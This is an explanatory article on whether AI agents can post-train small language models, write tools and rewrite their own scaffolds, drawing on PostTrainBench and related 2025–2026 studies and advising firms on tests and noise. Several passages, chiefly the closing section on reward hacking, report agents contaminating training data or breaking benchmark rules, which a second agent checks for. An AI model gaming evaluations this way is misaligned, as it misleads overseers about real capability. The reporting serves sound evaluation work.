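# Can AI agents build their own training pipelines and tools for routine tasks?

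## What an automated training pipeline is and how it is tested

In an automated training pipeline, an AI agent fits a language model to a particular task without an engineer's help. A person describes the task, and the agent finds or writes training examples, trains a model on them, tests the result and delivers it. Most of the evidence on how well agents do this dates from 2026, and much of it comes from a test that Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues introduced in *PostTrainBench* (2026).

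Suppose a firm receives a few hundred invoices a week, each supplier uses its own layout, and a clerk copies the date, amount and account code from each one into a ledger. The firm could ask a coding agent to build a small model that does only this. An agent here is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a command line, files and web search until it has completed a task. The software that runs the loop is called the scaffold. It gives the model its context, runs the commands the model writes and adds their output to the context for the next round. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are scaffolds.

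### What the agent has to do

The work starts from a model that someone else has trained at great expense. Often this is a base model, which has only been trained to predict the next piece of text (a token) across an enormous amount of writing. A base model has learned a lot but makes a poor assistant. Given an invoice and asked for the amount due, it may just continue with more invoice text. The RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* explains that testers put worked examples in the prompt because base models cannot handle a question on its own.

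Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining and makes the model useful for tasks. Developers usually post-train their own base models and release the result as an instruction-following version, here called the official instruct model. The target model is the model that the agent trains, and it is usually far smaller than the model that drives the agent.

The basic method of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It needs examples that pair an input with a good answer, such as the text of an invoice with the correct ledger entry. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that each token of the good answer becomes more probable. Formally, it minimises the sum of −log p(token | input and earlier tokens) over all the answer tokens.

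Adjusting every weight takes a lot of GPU memory. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that needs less. It keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and B and A share an inner dimension of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no example answers. The target model writes its own attempts, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The method suits tasks where a program can check the answer, for instance by testing whether the line items on an invoice add up to the total. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* describes SFT followed by RL with checkable rewards as the current state of practice for models that reason at length before answering. Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a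 stronger one, often through SFT with those outputs as the example answers.

All of these methods need a held-out test, a set of examples kept out of training and used only to measure the finished model. If test invoices or close copies of them get into the training data, which researchers call contamination, the model can score well from memory and still fail on new invoices.

Training in the strict sense is a modest share of the job. In *RSI-Prime*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected 350 complete runs in which agents trained models, and used a language model to identify and label 90,738 decisions in them. These decisions fall into five groups, which can serve as a list of the pipeline's stages.

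- Data preparation: choosing sources, generating and filtering examples, deciding on their format and on the mix.
- Model training: the starting weights, the learning objective, and settings such as the learning rate.
- Evaluation and diagnosis: testing each version and working out what went wrong.
- Composition and delivery: picking the final version, merging weights where there are several sets, and packaging the model so that it runs elsewhere.
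- Runtime support: installing software, managing disk space, restarting and repairing scripts that crash.

Evaluation and diagnosis accounted for 38% of the decisions and data preparation for 27%. The remaining third covered model training, packaging and housekeeping. Zheng and colleagues kept only runs that substantially improved the target model, so the proportions in failed runs may well differ.

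### What earlier systems left to people

Researchers were automating this kind of work before language-model agents existed. From the early 2010s, researchers in automated machine learning (AutoML) wrote programs that search for good settings. Auto-WEKA (2013), for example, tried combinations of a learning algorithm and its settings on the user's data and kept the one that made the fewest errors on examples set aside for checking. Later programs also searched for good neural network layouts. People still had to turn the task into a prediction problem, collect and label the data, choose the measure of success and set the range of options the program would search. For the invoices, an AutoML tool could have chosen a good classifier for the account codes, but only after somebody had done most of the work by turning a few thousand invoices into a labelled table.

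Language-model agents took over more of the programming. MLAgentBench (2023) gave agents 13 tasks in which, as Rank and colleagues summarise it, they received a dataset and a task description and had to develop or improve a model. The agent did the engineering, but a person had already found the data and decided what to measure. TrainerAgent, a system from the same year, accepted a request in ordinary language and divided the job among four agents, for planning, data, training and deployment. It relied on standard training scripts and written procedures that people had prepared, and its developers demonstrated it on worked cases but did not compare it with other systems. *LaMDAgent* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2025) applied an agent to the post-training of language models. The agent searched over which methods to apply (SFT, training on preferences between answers, merging of models), what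 to apply them to and in what order. It found a pipeline that raised accuracy on tool use by 9.0 points without harming the model's ability to follow instructions. This is still a search over combinations of known components, closer to AutoML than to the work of an engineer who builds a pipeline from scratch with internet access.

### The PostTrainBench setup

In March 2026, Rank and colleagues gave their agents something close to the empty folder. Each agent receives a base model, the name of a benchmark, web access and ten hours on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU. It gets no starter code, training data or recommended settings. Its instructions are to reach the highest score it can and never to ask the user for feedback. The base models are Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B from Alibaba, SmolLM3-3B from Hugging Face and Gemma-3-4B from Google. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions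 of weights. All four are small enough for a firm to run on a single graphics card.

Four models and seven benchmarks give each agent 28 pairs of model and task. Rank and colleagues ran the leading agents, each in its own developer's scaffold, three times on every pair, and the others once. The scaffold matters a good deal. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7% in OpenAI's Codex CLI but 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative, so a score reflects both the agent's underlying model and its scaffold.

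| Benchmark | What the target model must do | Base models, average | Official instruct models, average | Weight in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 1.7% | 29.2% | 22.7% |
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions | 8.5% | 36.2% | 22.5% |
| HealthBench-Easy | Give health advice over several turns | 9.5% | 43.3% | 18.4% |
| HumanEval | Complete Python functions from their descriptions | 12.8% | 71.5% | 10.6% |
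| GSM8K | Solve grade-school word problems | 20.4% | 87.0% | 9.4% |
| ArenaHard-Writing | Write creatively, against a rival model's text | 1.3% | 70.2% | 9.0% |
| BFCL | Turn a request into an exact function call | 1.5% | 85.0% | 7.5% |

GPT-5-mini, a language model, grades the writing and health tasks, and automatic checks grade the rest. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, takes the combined score as a sign of broad competence at post-training, since no single model or task determines it. The separate benchmark scores are more informative for somebody with one narrow task. BFCL is the closest to the invoice case, because the target model has to read ordinary language and produce a short structured output with every value correct, but it has the smallest weight in the combined score.

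The base models average only 8.5% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test with four options, where guessing would give 25%. They score this low because they often fail to answer in a form that the evaluation script can read. Rank and colleagues did not let agents change how the script presents its questions, because they wanted gains to come from training alone. With worked examples in the prompt and without the chat formatting, the same four models average 22.6% on GPQA, and their overall score rises from 7.5% to 18.1%. A fair part of what an agent can gain on PostTrainBench therefore comes from teaching the target model to answer in the right form, which makes the benchmark a weaker test of whether agents can add knowledge or reasoning. This matters less for routine work, where the right form is often a large part of what the customer wants.

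The agent may not train on the benchmark's test questions or answers, or alter the evaluation script or its templates. It may fine-tune only the base model it was given, so it can't download the official instruct model and submit that instead. The finished model must run with the software that was on the machine at the start. After the run, a second agent, which uses GPT-5.1 Codex, checks the first agent's code for test data and substituted models. A flagged run receives the score of the original base model, but some agents still broke the rules.

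The rules let the agent read the benchmark's questions and run the evaluation script as often as it likes during its ten hours. The test is held out from the target model's training, but the agent can try several versions of the model on the test questions and submit the one that does best, which slightly inflates the final score. The agent also starts with a finished test and a script that computes the score. The firm with the invoices has neither, and would have to build them or ask the agent to.

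Later versions of the benchmark differ, so scores from different versions cannot be compared. Zheng and colleagues use version 1.2, which has six tasks, no function calling, and different weights.

### Measuring the gap closed

A score of 25% on AIME means little to anybody who does not know where the model started or what a model of that size can reach. Several papers therefore relate the gain to the official instruct model's gain over the same base model:

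gap closed = (trained model − base model) ÷ (official instruct model − base model)

Zheng and colleagues keep only runs where this ratio is above one half. In their results, Qwen3-4B scores 3.33% on AIME 2025 as a base model and 53.33% in its official instruct version. An agent driven by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 trained the base model to 25.33%, closing 22 points of the 50-point gap, or 44%. A ratio of 0% means training did not change the score, and a negative ratio means it lowered the score. A ratio above 100% means the agent's model beat the developer's own on that test, which has happened, notably on function calling.

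PostTrainBench's overall score also measures the gap closed. Each benchmark's weight is 1 ÷ (official instruct − base), using the averages in the table, and Rank and colleagues then scale the weights to sum to one. A gain times its weight is therefore proportional to the gap closed on that benchmark. This makes the overall score a plain average of the seven gap-closed figures on a shifted scale, where 7.5% means no gap closed and 51.1% means all of it. The best agent's 23.2% in March 2026 corresponds to 36% of the gap, and the 27.9% in the ICML 2026 version of *PostTrainBench* corresponds to 47%.

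The measure has two weaknesses. First, it is noisy when the gap is small. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and the average gap there is 27.5 points, or about eight problems. With a gap of that size, one problem more or less moves a target model's result by 12 percentage points, and this benchmark carries the largest weight. Second, the comparison is uneven. Official post-training takes thousands of GPU-hours and has to produce a model that can chat, write code, handle many languages and behave safely, while the agent has ten hours and only has to raise the score on one test. An agent that closes the whole gap on function calling may still produce a model that is worse than the official one at everything else, though this would not matter to a firm that only needs a model to handle its invoices.

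### One run from start to finish

Rank and colleagues published a condensed record of one run in which Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released in November 2025, worked in Claude Code to train Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval. The agent first wrote a list of seven tasks, checked the time and confirmed that it had an H100. It then tested the base model on 20 HumanEval problems, and the model scored 0.

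Next it searched the web for a public set of programming exercises and wrote a training script that used SFT with LoRA. To prevent contamination, the script dropped any example that defined a function with one of more than 70 names from HumanEval. This is a sensible precaution, but it would clearly miss a copied problem if the function had been renamed.

The agent's first training run, two passes over 203,178 examples, was far too large. The command timed out after 5 hours and 43 minutes, when the run was 38% complete and had nine hours left. Nothing from that run contributed to the result. Each step took roughly two seconds, so a trial of a few minutes would have shown that the job needed nearly fifteen hours.

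With 3 hours and 57 minutes left, the agent cut the job to 20,000 examples, one pass and larger batches. This time training finished, but the evaluation script could not load the model. Gemma 3 handles images as well as text, so the software needed a configuration file for preparing images, which the agent's script had not saved with the model. The agent worked this out from the error message and downloaded the missing file from the base model's page. The model then solved 43 of 150 HumanEval problems, or 28.7%. Another training run, with 30,000 examples and two passes, raised the score to 56 of 150, or 37.3%, and the agent copied that version into the submission folder.

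*TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper on agents that do post-training, provides reference scores for judging the agent's 37.3% on HumanEval: 0.61% for a base model and 69.51% for its official instruct version. These scores appear to be for Gemma-3-4B, because they are listed with a function-calling score of 67%, the same score Rank and colleagues give for the official Gemma model. If so, the agent closed about 53% of the gap between the two versions. This figure is approximate because the agent's last check covered 150 of HumanEval's 164 problems. The run was also chosen as an illustration, and the same agent averaged 29.3% on HumanEval across all four target models.

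The run took 104 turns of the loop over 9 hours and 20 minutes, and using Claude Opus 4.5 cost $4.62. Renting the H100 for that long would add $23 to $28, at the $2.50 to $3 an hour that Rank and colleagues assume.

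## Choosing between a prompt, a tool and a trained model

Training a small model is cheap, at around $30 a run, but a firm may not need one. A general model with clear instructions can already do many routine tasks, and for others an agent can write a short program that needs no model. Three jobs illustrate the choice. An accounts office wants to rename its invoice files by supplier, date and invoice number. A support desk wants to sort messages into the firm's own categories. A laboratory wants help with the ambiguous cells on its slides, which its staff sometimes disagree about.

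An agent can adapt a general system to such a job in four ways. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Method | What changes | Data it needs | Time to correct a mistake | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The text the model reads before each input | None to start with, then some cases with known answers to compare versions | Minutes | The model misreads the text, or nobody can put the task into words |
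| Stored notes | A growing list of lessons that the scaffold adds to the prompt | Corrected answers, or another reliable sign of success | Minutes | Wrong lessons pile up because nobody corrects the answers |
| Script or tool | Program code that the agent writes once and reuses | A few example inputs with the right results | Minutes to hours | An input has a form that the rule does not cover |
| Trained model | The model's weights | Many examples with good answers, or a program that can score attempts | Hours to days | New inputs differ from the training examples, or the task itself changes |

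Zheng and colleagues divide research on self-improving agents in a similar way, into work on memory and skills, on the agent's program, and on the model's weights. People can read notes and code, so when a note causes a mistake, somebody can find the line and delete it. A trained model can't be corrected this way, but it can learn distinctions that nobody knows how to write down, and it doesn't need a long prompt for every input.

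### Better instructions

A person improves a prompt by reading the model's mistakes and rewriting the text. DSPy, an open-source library for building programs from language-model calls, includes optimisers that automate this work. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes one that learns from written feedback as well as scores.

GEPA runs the current prompt on a small batch of training cases and collects the outputs, the scores and any explanation of the scores, such as a compiler's error messages. A language model reads these and writes a new prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same batch, GEPA tests it on a separate validation set and adds it to a pool.

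The optimiser picks the next prompt to revise from those with the best score on at least one validation case, so a prompt that solves an unusual kind of case stays in the pool even if its average score is mediocre. With this rule, Qwen3-8B gained an average of 12.4 points over four tasks, compared with 6.1 when the optimiser always revised the prompt with the best average score.

Agrawal and colleagues also trained the same model on the same six tasks with GRPO, a common RL algorithm. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. The untuned model averaged 45.2%. GRPO raised this to 48.9% and GEPA to 54.9%.

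GEPA won on five of the six tasks, and its lead was largest on tasks that required searching several documents. On HotpotQA, one of these tasks, GEPA scored 62.3% and GRPO 43.3%. The starting prompt for the second search only told the model to produce a query from the question and a summary. GEPA's version, written for a different model, explained that the second search should look for whatever the first had missed. The model could probably already do this but needed the task explained.

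GRPO scored higher on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, 38.0% to 32.0%. Advice presumably helps less there, because the task is already clear and improvement requires better reasoning.

I would expect neither result to settle the matter for a firm with labelled data, because the comparison leaves out SFT.

With a few thousand labelled messages, the usual first step would be supervised fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning budget was also modest. Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects use up to hundreds of thousands of attempts.

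In a rougher comparison from PostTrainBench, putting worked examples in the base models' prompts produced about two thirds of the gain that the best agent of March 2026 got from ten hours of training.

Prompts also need retesting after even harmless-looking edits, because they can break in unexpected ways. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to look for a prompt that lowered performance while still describing the task correctly. A few sentences of trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%, because the model mostly printed the answer placeholder instead of an answer.

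### Notes that accumulate

A firm may have hundreds of small conventions, more than anybody would put in a prompt at the start. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes ACE, a system that collects such conventions from experience. A model attempts a task. A second call to the same model reads the attempt and its outcome and draws lessons, and a third turns the lessons into short entries. Ordinary code then adds the entries to a list, removes near-duplicates and records how often each entry helped or misled the model.

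The separate entries matter because models are bad at rewriting long notes. In a trial with an earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the notes as 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it reached without notes.

One of ACE's tests, FiNER, resembles the support desk's job. The model labels each item in financial filings as one of 139 types. DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, scored as follows.

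| Method on FiNER | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Default prompt | 70.7% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 72.3% |
| GEPA | 73.5% |
| ACE, with correct labels | 78.3% |
| ACE, without labels | 71.1% |
| ACE, without labels, learning during use | 67.3% |

Almost all of the gain depended on the labels. Without them, notes the system gathered during use made the model worse than it was at the start. Labels mattered much less on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps such as email, where an agent can see whether its code ran. ACE raised the average there from 42.4% to 59.4% with labels and to 57.2% without. Putting a support message in the wrong folder produces no error, so a support desk would have to supply the corrections.

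Long notes cost less than their length suggests because providers discount text that a model has recently processed. In a test with GPT-5.1, this discount cut input costs by 82.6%.

### Tools that an agent writes once

An agent can also store what it has learned as code. The best-known early example is Voyager, an agent driven by GPT-4 that played the video game Minecraft by writing small programs. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, gave it a skill library that works like this:

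1. GPT-4 writes a program for the current task, such as crafting a stone shovel, and the game runs it.
2. Error messages and reports from the game go back into the prompt, and GPT-4 revises the program, for up to four rounds.
3. A separate call to GPT-4 checks whether the task is complete. If it is, the program goes into the library with a short description.
4. For a new task, the system finds the five programs whose descriptions fit best and puts them in the prompt, so that new programs can call old ones.

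To test the library, Wang and colleagues moved the agent to a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, three times each. With the library, the agent completed all 12 trials and needed 18 to 21 rounds of prompting on average, depending on the task. Without it, the agent completed 11 trials and needed 26 to 36 rounds. The library mainly saved time on these tasks, though there were few trials.

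Since GPT-4 checked its own work, a faulty program could have entered the library and spread into later programs. An office can guard against this by testing every saved tool on a few files with known results. Some later agents write tools in the middle of a job. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which extends its own tools while it repairs software.

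### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

The scaffold is code, so a coding agent can edit it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) started with an agent that had a command line and a crude editor, which could only show or replace whole files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent read the logs of its own attempts, proposed one change and made it in its own code. Every new version that could still edit code went into the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

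The share of solved tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, rose from 20.0% to 50.0% without any change to the weights. The best agent could view chosen lines, replace a single piece of text, and pick the best of several attempts. Two comparison systems did worse, one in which the original agent made all the edits and one that kept only the latest version.

Selection can inflate such a gain. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, which is far too long for a routine office task.

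*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more economical design, in which a model makes small edits to a fixed set of scaffold settings. The system groups the model's failures by cause, then prompts the same model for several edits. It accepts an edit only if the number of passes rises on at least one of two task sets and falls on neither. The system shows the model its failures from only one of the sets.

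The final scaffold beat the initial one for all three models on all three benchmarks. Overall gains ranged from 3.5 points for GLM-5 on SWE-bench to 40.6 points for the same model on AppWorld. The edits were ordinary. MiniMax M2.5 often finished without producing the required file, so its new instructions were to create a first version early. Qwen3.5 kept repeating failed commands, so its new instructions prohibited this.

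These gains should be discounted somewhat. Results on both task sets determine which edits are kept, so neither set is an untouched test. On SWE-bench, GLM-5 improved from 48.5% to 50.0% on the set whose failures it never saw, which is one more success in 66 attempts. The initial scaffold was also deliberately bare, so a firm that already uses Claude Code or Codex CLI should expect smaller gains.

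The Darwin Gödel Machine is weaker outside coding because people wrote the step that proposes changes specifically for coding. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agent edit that step too. In one test, the agent predicted whether conferences had accepted or rejected research papers. The score rose from zero to 71%, but the first agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format. A human-built reviewer agent scored 63%, and a Darwin Gödel Machine adapted to the task by hand scored 59%. The difference between 71% and 59% was not statistically significant over five runs, so the firmer finding is that the system did not need manual adaptation.

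An edit that improves average performance can still make some tasks worse. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists overfitting, hidden failures and losses on rare but important tasks among the unsolved problems. In an accounts office, a change that speeds up ordinary invoices might break credit notes, which arrive once a month. Edits can also increase token use. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) describes a system, SoL-Pi, that evaluates edits by both the tokens they use and the tasks they solve.

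### What carries over to new tasks and models

A firm will change models often, so it matters whether prompts and tools survive the change. Several of these experiments tested this.

| What the researchers moved | Where they moved it | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA's prompts for Qwen3-8B | GPT-4.1 Mini, same six tasks | 53.0% | 62.0% |
| Scaffold evolved on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, same benchmark | 19.0% | 59.5% |
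| The same scaffold | o3-mini, same benchmark | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| The same scaffold | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Scaffold evolved on Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Voyager's skill library | AutoGPT, another agent, on unfamiliar tasks | 0 of 12 trials | 4 of 12 trials |

Prompts tuned for one model worked fairly well on another. GPT-4.1 Mini gained 9.0 points from prompts that GEPA had tuned for a weaker model, compared with 12.2 points from prompts tuned for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. For notes moved from a strong model to a weak one, *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports a loss 4–7% smaller than with earlier methods, which suggests that some loss is normal.

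Scaffolds transferred less consistently between tasks. The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the one evolved there, but the Polyglot scaffold helped little on SWE-bench. This may be because SWE-bench tasks often require edits across several files, while Polyglot tasks mostly involve one, and tools built for harder tasks can also handle easier ones. General tools, such as a better editor, are likely to transfer more widely than Self-Harness's instructions, which compensate for one model's weaknesses.

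The procedure for making improvements can carry over too. In *Hyperagents*, an improver from earlier runs on paper review and robotics produced a grader for mathematics solutions that scored 63% after 50 rounds. The original improver's grader still scored zero, again partly because of the answer format. The transferred improver had acquired a log of scores and a memory of what it had tried. In runs of 200 rounds that allowed further self-improvement, the original reached 61% and the transferred one 64%. This difference is not significant, so the earlier experience may have given the transferred improver only a head start.

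Trained weights are less portable. LoRA matrices fit only the model they were trained on, so a firm that switches to a new base model has to train again, though it can reuse the data.

### A decision procedure

The evidence favours trying the methods that are easiest to undo before training anything.

1. Collect a few dozen real cases and agree on the right answers.
2. If somebody can write the rule down completely, have an agent write a script and test it on those cases.
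3. Otherwise, give a general model written instructions and some worked examples, and count its errors.
4. If the remaining errors come from conventions that somebody can explain, add them as notes or run a prompt optimiser.
5. Train a model if errors persist and there are enough reliable examples, or if the volume is so large that a small model would be much cheaper to run.

Renaming invoices stops at step 2 if the supplier, date and number already exist as data, such as in a ledger export. The script should record the old names so that staff can undo a bad run. If the details appear only in the documents, and every supplier uses its own layout, a general model can read the three values and the script can build the name. The likely failure is a misread date that goes unnoticed, because 03/04/2026 means 3 April on one supplier's invoices and 4 March on another's. A note on each supplier's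 date format fixes that, and a trained model would add little.

The support desk will probably spend most of its time on steps 3 and 4. It can start with a definition of each category and a few borderline messages, then turn staff corrections into notes. The FiNER results suggest that this could raise accuracy by several points, as long as staff keep making corrections. If the firm later splits "refunds" into two categories, somebody can change the prompt the same morning, whereas a trained model would need relabelled examples and another training run. Training a model makes more sense once the categories are stable and the volume is high, and by then the corrections can serve as training data.

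The laboratory is the most likely of the three to need a trained model. Experts often recognise a cell without being able to say how, and a slide's appearance depends on the laboratory's stains and scanner. Written criteria are still worth trying, since the best paper-review agents in *Hyperagents* relied on checklists and explicit decision rules. But all the experiments described here used text or code, so the case for training on slides is based on reasoning rather than a measured comparison.

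The laboratory should first have two experts label the same cells independently. If they agree on 85% of the ambiguous cells, a model that matches either expert on 85% of them performs about as well as a second expert, and a higher score may only mean that it has learned one expert's habits. CodeCut's *Automate Model Tuning with an Agentic Training Loop*, a programming tutorial, advises against leaving an agent to tune a model unattended when the output needs human judgement. An expert should therefore review the model's errors between training runs, and a person should check the cells that the finished model labels with the least confidence.

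## Building the test and detecting false gains

A few dozen cases with agreed answers are enough to compare two prompts. Training a model requires a larger test, and somebody has to build it before training starts, because once an agent has gathered its data, it is hard to be sure which invoices it has already used. According to the RLHF Book's lecture on evaluation, developers use benchmark numbers to choose their data mix, their settings and the version they release. An agent does the same, so mistakes in the test can easily cause mistakes in the model.

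### A test for the invoices

The accounts office has to decide what counts as a right answer. Suppose the model gets the date, the amount and the account code right 97% of the time each, and the errors are independent. It then gets all three right on 0.97³, or about 91%, of invoices. If a clerk must reopen any invoice with a mistake, 91% is the useful figure. Some mistakes are also more serious than others. A wrong amount can lead to a wrong payment, so the office could score amounts separately and set a minimum for them. If the model may pass difficult invoices to a clerk, the test needs to measure both the share it passes on and the error rate on the rest.

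Past ledger entries can supply the answers, but they include the clerks' own mistakes. If 2% of the entries are wrong, a perfect model would score 98%.

It is better to test on suppliers kept out of training entirely, plus invoices from the most recent weeks, than on a random split of the invoices. A random split would put every regular supplier in both the training data and the test, so the model could do well by memorising layouts. Scores on the unseen suppliers estimate how the model handles a new layout, and scores on the recent weeks estimate how it will do on next month's ordinary invoices.

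The office needs three sets of examples. The model learns from the training set. The agent uses the tuning set as often as it likes to compare versions and study their mistakes. The office uses the final test once, on the exact files it will deploy. PostTrainBench lets its agents run the official evaluation throughout, so the same examples serve as both tuning set and final test. An office can avoid this by keeping the final test on a computer the agent cannot reach.

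Testing the exact files an agent delivers matters because agents make mistakes in packaging and settings. *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses 1,338 PostTrainBench runs and also reports new ones. In one of the new runs, the agent delivered a worse model for HumanEval than another it had trained and tested. In a second, a configuration file accidentally limited the target model's answers to 2,048 tokens. With that limit, one trained version solved one of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and another solved two. After the agent corrected the file, each solved seven.

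### How much of a score is luck

If a model answers a share p of n test questions correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% margin is 1.96 times as large. Claude Opus 4.5's HumanEval run, described earlier, ended at 37.3% on 150 problems. The standard error is 3.9 points and the margin is 7.7, so the model's true accuracy on problems of this kind could plausibly be between 30% and 45%.

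| Test questions | Margin if the score is near 50% | Margin if the score is near 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.9 points | ±6.0 points |
| 150 | ±8.0 points | ±3.5 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | ±1.9 points |
| 1,319 (the full GSM8K test) | ±2.7 points | ±1.2 points |

Comparing two versions problem by problem on the same test is more precise than comparing their percentages. The agent's previous version solved 43 of the 150 problems and the last one solved 56, a difference of 13. Only problems that exactly one version solved help show which is better. If there are d of these, the standard error of the difference is about √d problems, so the gain is distinguishable from chance at the usual 95% level only if d is below 44. An agent can easily save the result for each problem and do this calculation.

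On AIME 2025, one problem is worth 3.3 points. Lim and colleagues treat a single solved problem as within the evaluation's normal variation. In one of their runs, the best version solved one problem and the delivered version repeatedly solved none. Quick checks are also unreliable. In a run where GPT-5.2 trained a model for HumanEval, tests on 20 to 50 problems overstated the score on the full benchmark.

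An office will want a low error rate, which takes a large test to confirm. A model that makes no mistakes on n invoices may still have a true error rate of up to about 3/n, so it takes about 300 invoices without a mistake to rule out an error rate above 1%.

These margins account only for chance in which questions the test includes. Results also vary between training runs, sometimes greatly. In Rank and colleagues' results, the models GPT-5.2 trained averaged 52.5% on function calling, with a standard deviation of 40.8 points between runs. This variation matters when ranking agents. The office can test just the one model it receives, but the next run may turn out differently.

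Choosing the version with the best test score biases that score upwards. Suppose an agent has ten versions, each with a true accuracy of 37.3%, and tests all of them on the same 150 problems. If their errors were independent, the best version would score roughly 43%, about 1.5 standard errors above its true accuracy. The agent would report a gain of about six points that came entirely from luck. In practice, versions of one model succeed and fail on many of the same problems, which makes the effect smaller.

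Picking the best-scoring version inflates scores most on small tests. Suppose ten versions each have a one-in-thirty chance of solving any given problem on a 30-problem AIME test. Each version's expected score is one problem, but if the results are independent, the best version will solve at least two problems 95% of the time and at least three 55% of the time. Agents have many chances to select this way, since the runs that Lim and colleagues analysed included 13.8 evaluations on average. Choosing a version on the tuning set and taking its score from the final test avoids this problem.

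### Tests and environments that agents write

The office could ask the agent to write the test too. For a simple extraction task, the agent would mostly have to gather cases and write a script that compares fields. For reinforcement learning, it would have to build more, including a task, a simulated environment in which the target model can attempt it, and a grader that scores the attempt. Researchers have mainly studied whether agents can build these environments, and the ones that haven't been checked are often broken.

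*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports that only 48.6% of tasks on simulated websites generated by language models had a workable sequence of steps within a set limit. Rule-based checks caught simple structural errors but missed faults in the workflow, and a single review by a language model still left many impossible tasks. Training in unchecked environments gave weak results because the target model often failed at tasks that were impossible. Checking the environments improved training, and adding rewards for partial progress improved it further.

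A task can also run properly and still be a poor test. *AutoGym* (2026) warns that tasks written in a single pass often have convoluted wording but are easy for a model about as capable as their author. Nearly every version would score high on such a test, so it would barely distinguish between them.

Graders have faults too. *Agent World Model* (2026) compares three kinds of grader by training target models with each. The first is a language model that reads the attempt. The second is code that compares the database before and after the attempt and checks the final answer. The third gives the code's findings to a language model, which decides the grade. A target model with 4 billion weights scored as follows.

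| Grader used in training | Function calling (BFCL v3) | Tool use in conversation (τ²-bench, one attempt) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 51.9% | 15.7% |
| Code | 55.7% | 14.9% |
| Combined | 64.5% | 22.6% |

Code alone can mark a good attempt as a failure when the environment is faulty, and a language model alone may accept a claim of success when nothing in the database has changed. The grader that combined the two was fairly consistent. When GPT-5.1 graded 100 attempts five times each, pairs of grades for the same attempt agreed 95.5% of the time. This measures only consistency, because a grader can repeat the same mistake.

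Developers of these systems mostly add automatic checks and discard whatever fails. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) describes a system that turns a request such as "generate 10 email management tasks" into tasks, starting data and scoring rules. A separate validating agent examines each result, and the system discards a task after three failed retries. A single review missed many faults in the simulated websites, so an office should not rely on the validator alone.

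Checking is much easier when there is an original to compare with. In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (2026), agents translated existing simulations into new code. The checks tested components alone and together, compared 100 complete episodes in the old and new versions, and tested whether behaviour learned in one version worked in the other. All five translations passed. Gemini 3 Flash translated the video game Pong for $0.05 and a simulated running robot for $3.26. An office that builds a new test has no original to compare it with, though its old ledger is a close substitute.

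People write faulty tests too, and language models can help find the faults. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) introduces BenchGuard, which compares a benchmark's instructions, solutions and grading scripts. It found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's developers confirmed, including some that made tasks unsolvable. On a set of 50 bioinformatics tasks, its findings exactly matched only 83.3% of the issues that experts had identified, but an audit of 50 such tasks cost less than $15, so there is little reason to skip one.

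*EvalBuilder* (2026) gives agents the related problem of building a cheap test that ranks models in the same order as an expensive one, including models the agent has not seen. The paper also measures whether the test's scores are well calibrated. Calibration matters more to an office than ranking, because a test can put two models in the right order and still misstate how many invoices each gets wrong.

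None of these results gives an error rate for tests that agents write for ordinary tasks like the invoices, so someone at the office should work through 20 or 30 of the test cases without seeing the agent's answers, then look into every disagreement. Someone should also check that the grading script gives full marks to correct answers and none to blank ones.

### Gains from breaking the rules

Reward hacking means raising the measured score without doing the intended task better. In March 2026, Rank and colleagues reported 23 contamination flags, all from five of the agents they had recently added to PostTrainBench. Claude Opus 4.6 received 12 flags in 84 runs, and eight of those flags were on HumanEval. Gemini 3.1 Pro received none.

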